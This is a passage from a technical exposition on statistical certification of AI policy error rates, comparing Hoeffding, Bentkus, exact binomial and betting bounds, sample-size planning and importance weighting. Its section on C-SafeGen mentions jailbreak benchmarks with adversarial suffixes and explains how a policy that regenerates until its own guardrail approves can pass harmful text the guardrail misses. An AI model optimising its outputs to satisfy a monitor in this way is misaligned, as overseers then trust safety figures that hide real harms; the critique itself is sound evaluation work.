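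A simple betting strategy shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the losses are fair coin tosses until the running total is some distance d ahead of its expected value, and every loss after that is exactly 1/2. The final total is then at least d ahead whenever the tosses were ever that far ahead. By the reflection principle, this is about twice as likely, for a long run of fair tosses, as being that far ahead at the end. A better proof could therefore reduce the constant by a factor of at most e/2, or about 1.36. Bentkus writes that simple proofs took priority over the best constants.

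This strategy is impossible when the losses are independent, but the constant must still be above 1. If every loss is exactly 0.05, the total over 1,000 cases is always 50, while a binomial count with the same mean is 50 or less only about 54% of the time. Bentkus calls finding the best constant for independent losses a very difficult problem.

Pelekis and colleagues have a partial improvement. For low totals, their result replaces e with

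(n − k)R / (nR − k)

for a whole number k between 0 and nR. In the running example this equals 2.4 at an error rate of 5%, which lowers the p-value from 0.0035 to 0.0031. At an error rate of 4.34%, where the Bentkus bound lies, it is 3.1 and thus worse than e, so it doesn't lower the upper bound at δ = 0.05. It helps when the observed total is far below the expected one, and becomes useless as the two approach each other. Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, built a p-value on an inequality named after the same three researchers, and likewise found it tighter than Hoeffding's and Bentkus's in some regions only.

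### The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound

Bates and colleagues combine two tail bounds by taking the smaller one. For R above the observed error rate k/n,

g(k/n; R) = the smaller of exp(−n · h(k/n, R)) and e · P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k)

where h is the relative entropy from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For fractional losses, k is the total loss, rounded up in the binomial term only. Inverting g gives the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues use g at R = α as a p-value.

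Reporting the smaller of two p-values normally raises the chance of certifying a policy that should fail. Suppose an evaluator splits the held-out set in half, computes a p-value from each half and reports the smaller one. For a policy that should fail, each p-value can fall below 0.05 with probability 5%, and because the halves are independent, at least one does so with probability up to 9.75%. For p-values with arbitrary dependence, this probability can reach 10%. The usual protection is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with δ/2.

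The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound needs no such correction because both terms bound the same probability, that of a total as low as the one observed. If that probability is at most 0.0076 and also at most 0.0035, it is at most 0.0035. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, makes the same point in terms of cut-offs. Each term certifies the policy for all totals up to some limit, so the smaller term certifies it up to the higher of the two limits. This is still a single range of totals, and its probability is already at most δ. In the split-sample case, however, the two p-values can lead to false certification on different draws of the data, so their error probabilities add up.

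Which term is smaller depends mainly on the number of errors. With no errors, h(0, R) equals −ln(1 − R), so the Chernoff–Hoeffding term is (1 − R)ⁿ. This is the probability of no errors, and the Bentkus term is e times as large. With one error, the Chernoff–Hoeffding term is less than e times the probability of exactly one error. The Bentkus term is e times the probability of at most one error, so it is larger at every sample size.

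From two errors on, the order is usually reversed. When errors are rare and n is large, the error count follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of errors nR. One can then state the upper bounds as expected numbers of errors and divide by n to get error rates. At δ = 0.05 they are:

| Errors observed | Chernoff–Hoeffding | Bentkus | Best hinge | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
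| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.74 | 5.93 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 7.69 | 7.63 | 6.64 | 6.30 |
| 5 | 12.63 | 12.16 | 11.26 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 19.85 | 18.99 | 18.23 | 16.96 |

With two errors, the Bentkus bound is lower than the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound for any δ below about 0.12, which covers the values people normally use.

The gap between the two p-values widens with the sample size. For an observed rate of 3% and a tolerance of 5%, the Chernoff–Hoeffding p-value is about 6 times the true probability with 1,000 cases and about 18 times with 10,000, while the Bentkus p-value stays at 2.7 times. The upper confidence bounds still differ only modestly, because at large sample sizes a small change in R changes the tail probability a great deal.

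### Is the factor e wasted on binary losses?

For a binary loss, the factor of e is unnecessary because the exact bound uses the same binomial tail without it. Bates and colleagues, who introduced the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, prefer the exact bound for binary losses.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound makes it harder to certify a good policy. In the running example, only the exact bound of 0.0405 would certify the policy at a tolerance of α = 0.042. At the original tolerance of 5%, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the exact bound certifies any policy that makes up to 38 errors, while the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows up to 35. A policy with a true error rate of 3.5% would therefore be certified in about 73% of evaluations with the exact bound and about 54% with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound also lowers the chance of certifying a policy with a true error rate of just over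 5%, from 4.4% to 1.4%. But the user has already accepted a 5% chance of this, and could get more protection directly by choosing a smaller δ.

The best reply is that the same code works for every loss between 0 and 1. An evaluator who scores some tasks as right or wrong and others by the share of correct fields can use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound for all of them, and the bound stays valid if someone later changes the scoring within that range. Kotte's experiments use both kinds of loss, binary for question answering and classification and fractional for extracting names and filling in structured records. They cover six language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which answer when a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstain.

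With δ = 0.1 and tolerances of at most 20%, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound certified 94 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and tolerance. The simple Hoeffding bound certified 51, a bound that uses the sample variance certified 72, and a test based on betting certified 80. The comparison somewhat favors the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, because Kotte computed the simple Hoeffding bound with δ/2 instead of δ and required the betting test to succeed under 22 different orderings of the data, although one ordering fixed in advance would be enough for validity. Kotte also simulated policies whose risk was exactly at the tolerance. In the worst case, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound wrongly certified 7.7% of them, within the allowed 10%.

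When the loss is known to be binary, convenience is a weak reason to use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, since choosing the exact bound takes one extra line of code. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is also not the best available for many fractional losses, because it ignores their variance. If the loss is 0.03 on each of 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.0434, the same as for 30 complete errors. For this reason, Bates and colleagues recommend a betting-based bound for fractional losses. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is most defensible when losses are nearly binary or when an evaluator wants one simple, valid method for everything.

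### A present-day use: C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to certify the safety of text from language models. As the language model writes, the policy uses a second model, called a guardrail, to rate the risk of each completed claim. If the risk is too high, the policy goes back to the end of the previous claim and the language model generates a new continuation. After too many failed attempts, the policy perturbs the language model's stored internal state to make a different continuation more likely.

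The loss here is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to the label "safe", so it can take fractional values such as 0.03 or 0.6. The exact binomial bound therefore doesn't apply, and Bentkus's bound needs the factor of e to cover these values. If human reviewers marked each output as harmful or harmless, or if the evaluator counted every output with a loss above 0.5 as an error, the loss would be binary and the exact bound would be the better choice, but either change would also alter what the certified number means.

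Kang and colleagues tested their claim-checking method on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added strings optimised to break the model's safety training. They compared it with ordinary generation and several other defences, including safety reminders in the prompt and picking the safest of ten responses. For each method, they computed the upper bound and compared it with the average loss on sampled test sets. The averages did not exceed the bounds and were generally close to them. The claim-checking method had the lowest bounds and the lowest average losses.

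Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the risk of an individual output, but the two inequalities in its proof limit only the average risk over prompts, so a single output can be far riskier than the certified figure. The choice of loss matters even more. The guardrail that decides when to rewrite a claim also supplies the loss, so the policy keeps trying until its output passes the same guardrail that is used to evaluate it. If the guardrail misses some kind of harmful text, the policy will let that text through and the evaluation will give it a low loss. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality and coverage. A more accurate constant in Bentkus's inequality would lower the certified figure slightly, but would not address harmful text that the guardrail rates as safe.

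## How many held-out cases a certificate needs

A certificate needs the fewest held-out cases when the policy makes no errors. A policy with true error rate R gets through n cases without an error with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound is at most α when this probability, computed at R = α, is at most δ:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α))

The Bentkus bound multiplies the probability by e, which adds 1 to ln(1/δ) in this formula. With no errors, the simple Hoeffding bound consists only of its margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and this is at most α when

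n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

For δ = 0.05, the smallest held-out sets that can produce a certificate are:

| Tolerance α | Exact binomial | Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 78 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 398 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,994 | 1,497,867 |

The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound equals the exact one when there are no errors, so the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound also needs only 59, 299 and 2,995 cases.

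When a policy makes no errors on the held-out cases, the exact bound needs about 3/α cases to certify an error rate of at most α. This is because a policy whose error rate equals α has a probability of about e^(−nα) of making no errors in n cases, and that probability falls to about 0.05 when nα reaches three. A tolerance ten times as strict therefore takes ten times as many cases. With the simple Hoeffding bound, it takes a hundred times as many, because the margin shrinks only as 1/√n.

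If a policy makes no errors on n held-out cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. For example, if none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup.

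For very rare errors, even 3/α cases can be too many to collect. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile of driving as a case. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

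A stricter failure probability δ requires far fewer extra cases than a stricter tolerance α, because the required number depends on δ only through its logarithm. At α = 0.05, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the exact requirement from 59 clean cases to 135. Testing several policies on the same data calls for a smaller δ, so it also adds relatively few cases.

### What each error costs

With α and δ both 0.05, the exact bound certifies a policy that makes one error on 93 cases, two on 124, three on 153, four on 181 or five on 208. The first error adds 34 to the number of cases needed, and the fifth adds 27. The increase slowly approaches 20 cases per further error, which is the average number of cases per error for a policy whose error rate equals the tolerance.

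The evaluator has to choose among these plans before the test. Suppose the evaluator plans to run 59 cases but, after a single error, runs 34 more, as if the plan had been 93 all along. A policy with a true error rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing at the second, for a total of about 7.5%, which exceeds δ.

Sample sizes between these values are a poor choice because the extra cases give the policy more chances to fail without allowing it more errors. The exact bound allows no errors with 59 to 92 cases, and one error with 93. A policy with a true error rate of 3% passes 17% of the time with 59 cases, 6% with 92 and 23% with 93.

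The bound also jumps when an error occurs. After 59 cases without an error it is just under 5%, and an error on the 60th raises it to 7.7%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which computes Clopper–Pearson intervals from sampled model outputs, lists these jumps as a shortcoming of the method. Another shortcoming it lists is that the lower limit on the rate of harmful outputs is zero when the sample contains none, but this doesn't affect certification, which uses the upper limit.

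### A formula for larger error counts

When the expected number of errors is more than a handful, a normal approximation gives a simple formula. If the true error rate is α, the observed rate is roughly normal with mean α and standard deviation √(α(1 − α)/n). Write z(δ) for the number of standard deviations below its mean at which a normal variable has probability δ of falling lower still. For δ = 0.05, this is 1.645. The exact bound certifies the policy when the observed rate r is at least z(δ) standard deviations below α, or

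n ≥ z(δ)² · α(1 − α) / (α − r)²

The Bentkus bound uses δ/e in place of δ, so z(δ/e) replaces z(δ). The number of cases needed for the same margin α − r therefore grows by the ratio of the squares:

| δ | z(δ)² | z(δ/e)² | Extra cases for Bentkus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 3.20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 2.71 | 4.36 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 5.41 | 7.18 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 9.55 | 11.40 | 19% |

The factor e adds between 1.5 and 1.9 to the square at each of these levels, so the proportional increase is smaller when the square is larger. At δ = 0.1, a common choice in research on risk control, the factor nearly doubles the number of cases needed.

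When r is close to α, the same approximation works for the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, with z(δ)² replaced by 2·ln(1/δ), which is 5.99 at δ = 0.05. The simple Hoeffding bound also replaces α(1 − α) with 1/4. For an observed rate of 3%, a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, the approximation gives about 320 cases for the exact bound, 520 for Bentkus and 3,750 for simple Hoeffding.

### The chance that a good policy passes

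All these bounds are valid at every sample size, but small samples limit what an evaluator can certify. With only ten cases and a tolerance of 5%, an evaluator cannot certify any policy, good or bad. A larger held-out set increases the test's power, which is the chance of certifying a policy whose error rate is acceptable.

The smallest possible test, with 59 cases and no errors allowed, has little power unless the policy's true error rate is far below the 5% tolerance. A policy with a true error rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a policy needs a true error rate of about 0.38%, a thirteenth of the tolerance.

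To plan a test, the evaluator needs a guess at the true error rate R and an acceptable chance β that a policy with that rate fails. The exact bound certifies the policy when the observed rate is at most α − z(δ)·√(α(1 − α)/n). For such a policy, the observed rate varies around R with standard deviation √(R(1 − R)/n). The policy therefore passes with probability 1 − β if the cut-off lies z(β) of these standard deviations above R. Solving for n gives

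n = [ (z(δ)·√(α(1 − α)) + z(β)·√(R(1 − R))) / (α − R) ]²

The same formula appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about testing the proportion of defective products. For the Bentkus bound, z(δ/e) replaces z(δ). For the simple Hoeffding bound, √(ln(1/δ)/2) replaces the whole first term in the numerator. With α = δ = 0.05, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly this many cases:

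| True error rate | Exact binomial | Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 360 | 2,000 |
| 3% | 630 | 900 | 4,700 |
| 4% | 2,700 | 3,800 | 19,300 |

The approximation agrees well with the exact binomial calculation here. With 630 cases, the exact bound allows up to 22 errors, and a policy with a true error rate of 3% makes 22 or fewer about 80% of the time. NIST gives a correction for whole-number counts, which would add 50 cases in this example.

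Improving the policy can reduce the number of cases needed more than changing the bound. At a true error rate of 3%, the exact bound needs about 270 fewer cases than the Bentkus bound. Lowering the true rate from 3% to 2% reduces the number needed with the exact bound by about 380. For a policy whose error rate is half the tolerance α, the exact bound needs about 20/α cases for an 80% chance of passing. This is nearly seven times the minimum of 3/α and a more realistic figure for planning.

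### The simulation by Bates and colleagues

Bates and colleagues simulated losses from distributions with known means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, using five sample sizes from 100 to 10,000 and δ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Some losses were binary (Bernoulli) and others were fractional, drawn from beta distributions. For each setting they generated a million samples, then measured validity by how often each bound was at least the true mean, and tightness by the median gap between the bound and the true mean.

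One of the bounds relied on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent values approximately normal. This bound adds z(δ) estimated standard deviations to the observed mean, and it often fell below the true mean when that mean was small and the sample wasn't large. The binomial formula shows how badly it does for binary losses. With a true error rate of 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the bound should hold 90% of the time, but its actual coverage is:

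| Cases | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 27% | 63% | 82% | 87% |

Most samples of 100 contain no errors at this rate. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and so is the bound.

The other four bounds are valid at every sample size, so the comparison is about how tight they are. For binary losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and a bound based on betting performed similarly, but Hoeffding–Bentkus was the tightest more often, especially when the mean or δ was small. The simple Hoeffding bound and the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance, were never the tightest. For fractional losses, the betting bound was the best throughout. The simulation did not include the exact binomial bound, which is never looser than Hoeffding–Bentkus for binary losses.

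Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in a simulation of language-model benchmarks. They drew each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated right and wrong answers to between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over all accuracies, including those of many models for which the normal approximation works well.

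Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. That is reasonable for error bars, where average coverage may be enough, but a certificate needs the stated coverage at every possible error rate. At α = δ = 0.05, a one-sided Wilson limit would certify a policy after 52 clean cases, and a policy with a true error rate of 5% passes that test 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian limit with a uniform prior equals the Clopper–Pearson bound with one extra correct case added to the data. It would certify a policy after 58 clean cases instead of 59, which raises the chance of false certification to 5.1%.

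### Are 1,000 to 10,000 cases enough?

Bates and colleagues conclude from their simulation that 1,000 to 10,000 held-out cases are enough for bounds that are not too conservative. Their rule of thumb is that the upper bound should be within 10% of the true risk. They suggest about 1,000 cases for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001.

For binary losses, only the first of these figures comes close to meeting the rule. With 10,000 cases and a true error rate of 0.001, the policy makes ten errors on average, and one standard deviation of the observed rate is about 32% of the true rate. An evaluator who sees ten errors gets an exact bound of 0.00154 at δ = 0.1, which is 54% above the true rate. By the normal approximation, a typical exact bound needs about 1,500 cases to come within 10% of the true rate when that rate is 0.1, 16,000 when it is 0.01, and 164,000 when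 it is 0.001.

The last figure is wrong even for fractional losses that barely vary. Suppose each of 10,000 observed losses is 0.001. These data could also come from a distribution in which the loss is 1 with probability 1 in 5,000 and 0.001 otherwise, because 13.5% of samples of that size would contain no loss of 1. The mean of that distribution is 0.0012. A bound below 0.0012 on these data would therefore fail more often than δ = 0.1 allows, so every valid bound must be at least 20% above 0.001.

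McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be set relative to the rate. A margin of four percentage points may be fine for a rate of 10%, but it is 40 times a rate of 0.1%. They suggest margins between 10% and 50% of the rate. With two-sided 95% intervals based on the normal approximation, a rate of 0.001 needs about 380,000 cases for a 10% margin and 15,000 for a 50% margin. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs more cases, about 34,000 instead of 24,000 for a 40% margin at that rate.

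Certification requires only that the bound be below the tolerance, not that it be close to the true rate. In the driving example, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times as many as the failure-free test requires.

Ten thousand cases are therefore useful at low error rates if the tolerance is far enough above the policy's true error rate. With a tolerance of 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the exact bound allows 12 errors on 10,000 cases, and a policy with a true error rate of 0.001 passes about 79% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.0011, the same policy would need roughly 660,000 cases for an 80% chance of passing. The advice to use 1,000 to 10,000 cases is sensible for tolerances of a few per cent, but for stricter ones the evaluator should calculate how many are needed.

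### A comparison on language-model outputs

Kotte certified 94 of 716 configurations with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, but only 51 with the simple Hoeffding bound. The configurations covered six models, eight datasets, up to six kinds of confidence score and tolerances of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, with δ = 0.1. For each configuration, Kotte used 60% of the data to choose and certify the confidence threshold for answering, and the rest as a test set.

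Most configurations failed under every bound because the models made too many errors, and more held-out cases can't certify a policy whose error rate is above the tolerance. Without abstention, the average loss across five of the models was between 33% and 80% on seven of the datasets. It was 3.3% on the eighth, where models filled in structured records.

Sample size still mattered on that last dataset. It has 600 examples, which leaves 360 for calibration. The simple Hoeffding margin in Kotte's version is then about 6.5 percentage points, so at a tolerance of 5% this bound could not have certified even a policy that made no errors. (The usual one-sided version has a margin of 5.7 points, which is also too wide.)

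Kotte also varied the share of data used for calibration and repeated the comparison on three random splits. The average share of configurations that each bound certified was:

| Calibration share | Simple Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

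The betting test certified more with 25% of the data than the simple Hoeffding bound did with 70%, so the choice of bound mattered most when data were scarce.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound certified every configuration that any of the other three bounds did. Over five random splits, it certified 479 configurations, 6 of which had a loss above the tolerance on the test set. The other bounds certified 261, 361 and 409, with one such violation each. Kotte kept those three as the main methods partly to preserve their record of no violations on the first split. That is a weak reason to prefer them, since the Hoeffding–Bentkus violation rate was about 1.3% and the user had accepted a failure probability of 10%.

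At tolerances of 25% and above, the simple Hoeffding bound certified more configurations than the empirical Bernstein bound. The Bernstein bound includes an extra term proportional to 1/(n − 1), and using the variance helps little when errors are common. In one case, a model answered 222 calibration questions and got 21.6% of them wrong. The simple Hoeffding bound was 0.298 and the empirical Bernstein bound was 0.316, so only the Hoeffding bound met the tolerance of 0.30. Kotte's comparison did not include the exact binomial bound, which applies here because the loss was binary and is about 0.256.

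## The range of the loss: costs, weights and fractional scores

All the bounds so far assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1. If an evaluator assigns a loss of 1 to a minor error and 5 to a serious one, the loss can reach 5. To bound the average loss when losses lie between 0 and B, the evaluator can divide each loss by B, apply any of the bounds, and multiply the result by B. R now stands for the expected loss, which can exceed 1.

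The price of a larger range is easiest to see when every held-out loss is zero. Dividing by B changes nothing, so the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound on the rescaled losses is still about ln(1/δ)/n. Multiplying back gives

upper bound ≈ B·ln(1/δ)/n

so n cases with range B provide as much evidence as n/B cases with range 1. No other method can avoid this. If a policy incurs a loss of B with probability slightly below ln(1/δ)/n, and no loss otherwise, more than a share δ of all samples will contain only zeros, and a valid bound has to allow for that policy. The simple Hoeffding bound fares worse. Its whole margin grows by the factor B and shrinks only as 1/√n, so it takes B² times as many cases to restore the original margin.

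With 1,000 cases, an average loss of 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Bound | B = 1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.069 | 0.224 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| Bentkus | 0.043 | 0.068 |

The total loss is 30 in both columns. When B is 5, the Bentkus bound is calculated as if that total came from six errors with a loss of 5 each. The relative uncertainty is greater with six errors than with thirty errors.

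If there are only two kinds of error, counting them separately can give a smaller upper bound on the expected loss. Suppose a minor error has a loss of 1 and a serious one has a loss of 5. The loss is then 1 for any error plus 4 more for a serious one. For 30 minor errors and no serious ones, the exact binomial bound at δ/2 is 0.0426 for the rate of all errors and 0.0037 for the rate of serious errors. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.0426 + 4 × 0.0037, or about 0.057, with a total failure probability of at most δ. About a quarter of this bound comes from the term for serious errors, even though the sample contained none.

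### Why the range has to come from outside the data

The evaluator can't use the largest observed loss as B. Suppose the loss is 1 on 3% of cases and 100 on one case in 2,000. The expected loss is 0.08, of which 0.05 comes from the rare large losses. About 61% of samples of 1,000 cases contain none of the large losses. An evaluator who then sets B to 1 will typically report a Bentkus bound of about 0.043, which is below the expected loss. The bound therefore fails in about 61% of evaluations instead of at most 5%.

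If the loss has no upper limit, no useful bound exists without further assumptions. Bates and colleagues derive this from a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, but it can also be shown directly. If we change any distribution of losses so that the loss is M/ε with a tiny probability ε, the expected loss becomes at least M, so a valid bound must be at least M with probability at least 1 − δ. But a sample of n cases includes none of the changed losses with probability at least 1 − nε. On data from the original distribution, the bound must therefore be at least M with probability at least 1 − δ − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like and M as large as we like, the bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

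One solution is to cap the loss by definition, such as by scoring any delay above an hour as one hour. The certificate then covers only the capped loss. Another is to assume a limit on the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean. Bates and colleagues use an inequality by Pinelis and Utev for this case. In their simulations they estimated the ratio from the sample, and the bound still held often enough. The normal approximation fell far short of its stated coverage for heavy-tailed losses. However, the bound is not guaranteed when the ratio is estimated, because a sample that misses the rare large losses will also give too low a ratio.

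### Unequal costs

Bates and colleagues give the example of a system that reads brain scans, where missing a stroke costs 100 and missing a normal scan costs 0.1. To certify an average cost of at most 1 with δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs about 300 cases without any loss. Dividing all the costs and the tolerance by 100 would not reduce this number, because it depends only on the ratio of the largest possible cost, B, to the tolerance.

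Sometimes the evaluator knows which cases can lead to a large loss. Hoeffding's 1963 paper gives a version of the simple bound for this situation, replacing nB² with the sum of the squared ranges. If 900 cases have a range of 1 and 100 have a range of 5, the margin is 0.071, compared with 0.194 if all 1,000 cases are given a range of 5. The evaluator must fix beforehand the number of cases from each category, in the proportions expected in use.

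Loper and Regier (2025), in *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables*, sharpen this version just as the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound sharpens the simple one. They solve a two-variable optimisation problem to find the exact worst case for the exponential method. In simulations with 200 variables of different ranges, their tail bound was often orders of magnitude smaller than Hoeffding's.

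### Importance weights

Importance weights can also give the loss a large range, even when every error counts as 1. Suppose 10% of the held-out images show night scenes, but the policy will operate only at night. The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each case by a weight w, which is the case's probability in use divided by its probability in the held-out distribution. Here w is 10 for night images and 0 for day images. The expected weighted loss over the held-out distribution equals the error rate in use, because the held-out probability cancels.

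The weighted loss can be as high as 10, so B is 10, and 1,000 images provide about as much evidence as 100. This makes sense because only about 100 of them show night scenes. (Weights correct for a change in which cases arrive, but not for a change in the right answer to a given case.)

The same method can evaluate a new policy on cases that an older policy handled. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, consider new policies that always take the same action in a given situation. If the old policy took that action 1% of the time, the weight is 100 when the recorded action matches and 0 when it doesn't. If the old policy never took it, the records contain no information about its consequences, and the weighted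 average doesn't correctly estimate the new policy's error rate.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping the largest weights can make the estimate less variable but generally biases it. Reducing the weight of an error lowers the estimated risk, so an upper bound computed from capped weights may be too low. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the full weights and proves a high-probability bound that depends on B and on the sum of the squared weights. One case with a weight of 100 adds as much to that sum as 10,000 cases with a weight of 1.

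### Discarding cases to keep the loss binary

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) avoids weighted losses by rejection sampling. For each held-out case, the evaluator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the case if the number is at most w/b, where w is the case's weight and b is an upper limit on the weights. A case that is twice as common in use as in the held-out distribution is therefore twice as likely to be kept as one that is equally common in both. The remaining cases are independent draws from the distribution in use, with their original binary losses, so the exact binomial bound applies to them.

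The weights average 1, so the expected number of cases kept is n/b. With 1,000 cases and weights of up to 5, about 200 remain. If the policy errs on six of these (3%), the exact bound is 0.058. The Bentkus bound for 1,000 weighted losses averaging 0.03 is 0.068, so in this example discarding 800 labelled cases gives a tighter bound.

The reason is that the proof of Bentkus's inequality replaces each fractional loss with a random loss of 0 or 1 that has the same mean. Rejection sampling actually makes this replacement, counting an error with weight w fully with probability w/b and otherwise not at all. The number of errors kept is then binomial, so the factor e is unnecessary. But the result depends on the random draws, so the evaluator may make them only once.

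Park and colleagues also describe a simpler method that keeps all the cases. If no weight exceeds b, the error rate in use is at most b times the held-out error rate, so certifying the policy at a tolerance of α/b on the original cases is enough. With b = 5 and α = 0.05, that tolerance is 1%, and a policy with a 3% error rate would almost certainly fail.

The evaluator rarely knows the weights exactly. Park and colleagues compute an interval for each weight from unlabelled examples. They then assume the worst case, using the upper end of the interval when the policy errs and the lower end when it doesn't. The chance that the intervals are wrong adds to the failure probability of the bound.

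They tested this on image classifiers that return a set of labels and err when the true label is missing. They allowed an error rate of 10%, set δ to 0.00001 and used 20,000 or 50,000 calibration images. When the classifier was used on infographics, a method that ignored the shift had an average error rate of 36.3%, against 7.8% for theirs. Over nine shifts, their average error rates ranged from 4.9% to 7.8%. But the classifier was poor at infographics, and their method kept the error rate down by returning an average of 216 of the 345 possible labels, which is of little practical use.

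### Conformal policy control

When the developer also controls the new policy, the policy itself can keep the weights small. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy trained for better performance. They combine the two by capping the ratio between their action probabilities at a number β:

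combined probability of an action ∝ the smaller of (new probability) and β × (safe probability)

The combined policy behaves like the safe policy when β is very small and like the new policy when β is very large. The system draws proposed actions from one of the two policies and rejects some of them, so that the accepted actions have the probabilities the combined policy assigns.

The procedure chooses β using held-out data from the safe policy and any earlier deployed versions. It starts with a small β and uses importance weights to estimate the risk of the combined policy at each value. The estimate includes one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight the next real case could have. The procedure raises β until the estimate would exceed α, then keeps the last value that passed.

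The guarantee limits the expected risk:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

Here ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case is replaced by another. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0595. The expectation averages over calibration sets as well as new cases. If half of all calibration sets led to a policy with a 9% error rate and the other half to one with 1%, the average would be 5% and the guarantee at 5% would hold, although the deployed policy would exceed 5% half the time. A certificate, as the term is used here, would limit the probability of exceeding 5% to δ. Prinster and colleagues describe their guarantee as marginal and consider this natural for decisions about deployment across a population. That is reasonable for an organisation that deploys many policies and cares about their average, but less so for someone who will use only one.

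The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. More than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints without control, while control kept the rate near the chosen level. Moderate settings also led to slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts.

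In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) seek the stronger kind of guarantee. They estimate the largest amount by which the procedure could underestimate the risk of any candidate policy, and add this margin to every risk estimate. The probability that the risk exceeds α is then at most δ in the limit of unlimited data, but this is not guaranteed for any particular sample size. In a test on medical answers without distribution shift, their method was less conservative than Learn then Test, which uses Hoeffding-type bounds. Learn then Test is more conservative in exchange for a guarantee that holds for finite samples.

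If the developer fixes β before seeing the held-out data and can compute the resulting weights, it is simpler to use rejection sampling and then apply the exact binomial bound, which gives an ordinary certificate for the combined policy.

### Losses that vary little

The Bentkus bound is loose for many fractional losses because it treats each loss as either 0 or the maximum, which gives the largest variance possible for a given mean. For a mean of 0.03 and a range of 0 to 1, that variance is 0.0291. If the actual losses have a standard deviation of 0.03, their variance is 0.0009, about 32 times smaller, but the bound does not use this smaller variance.

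The empirical Bernstein bound takes the observed variance into account. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, developed the version that Bates and colleagues use. The evaluator computes the average loss and the sample standard deviation s, and then adds two terms:

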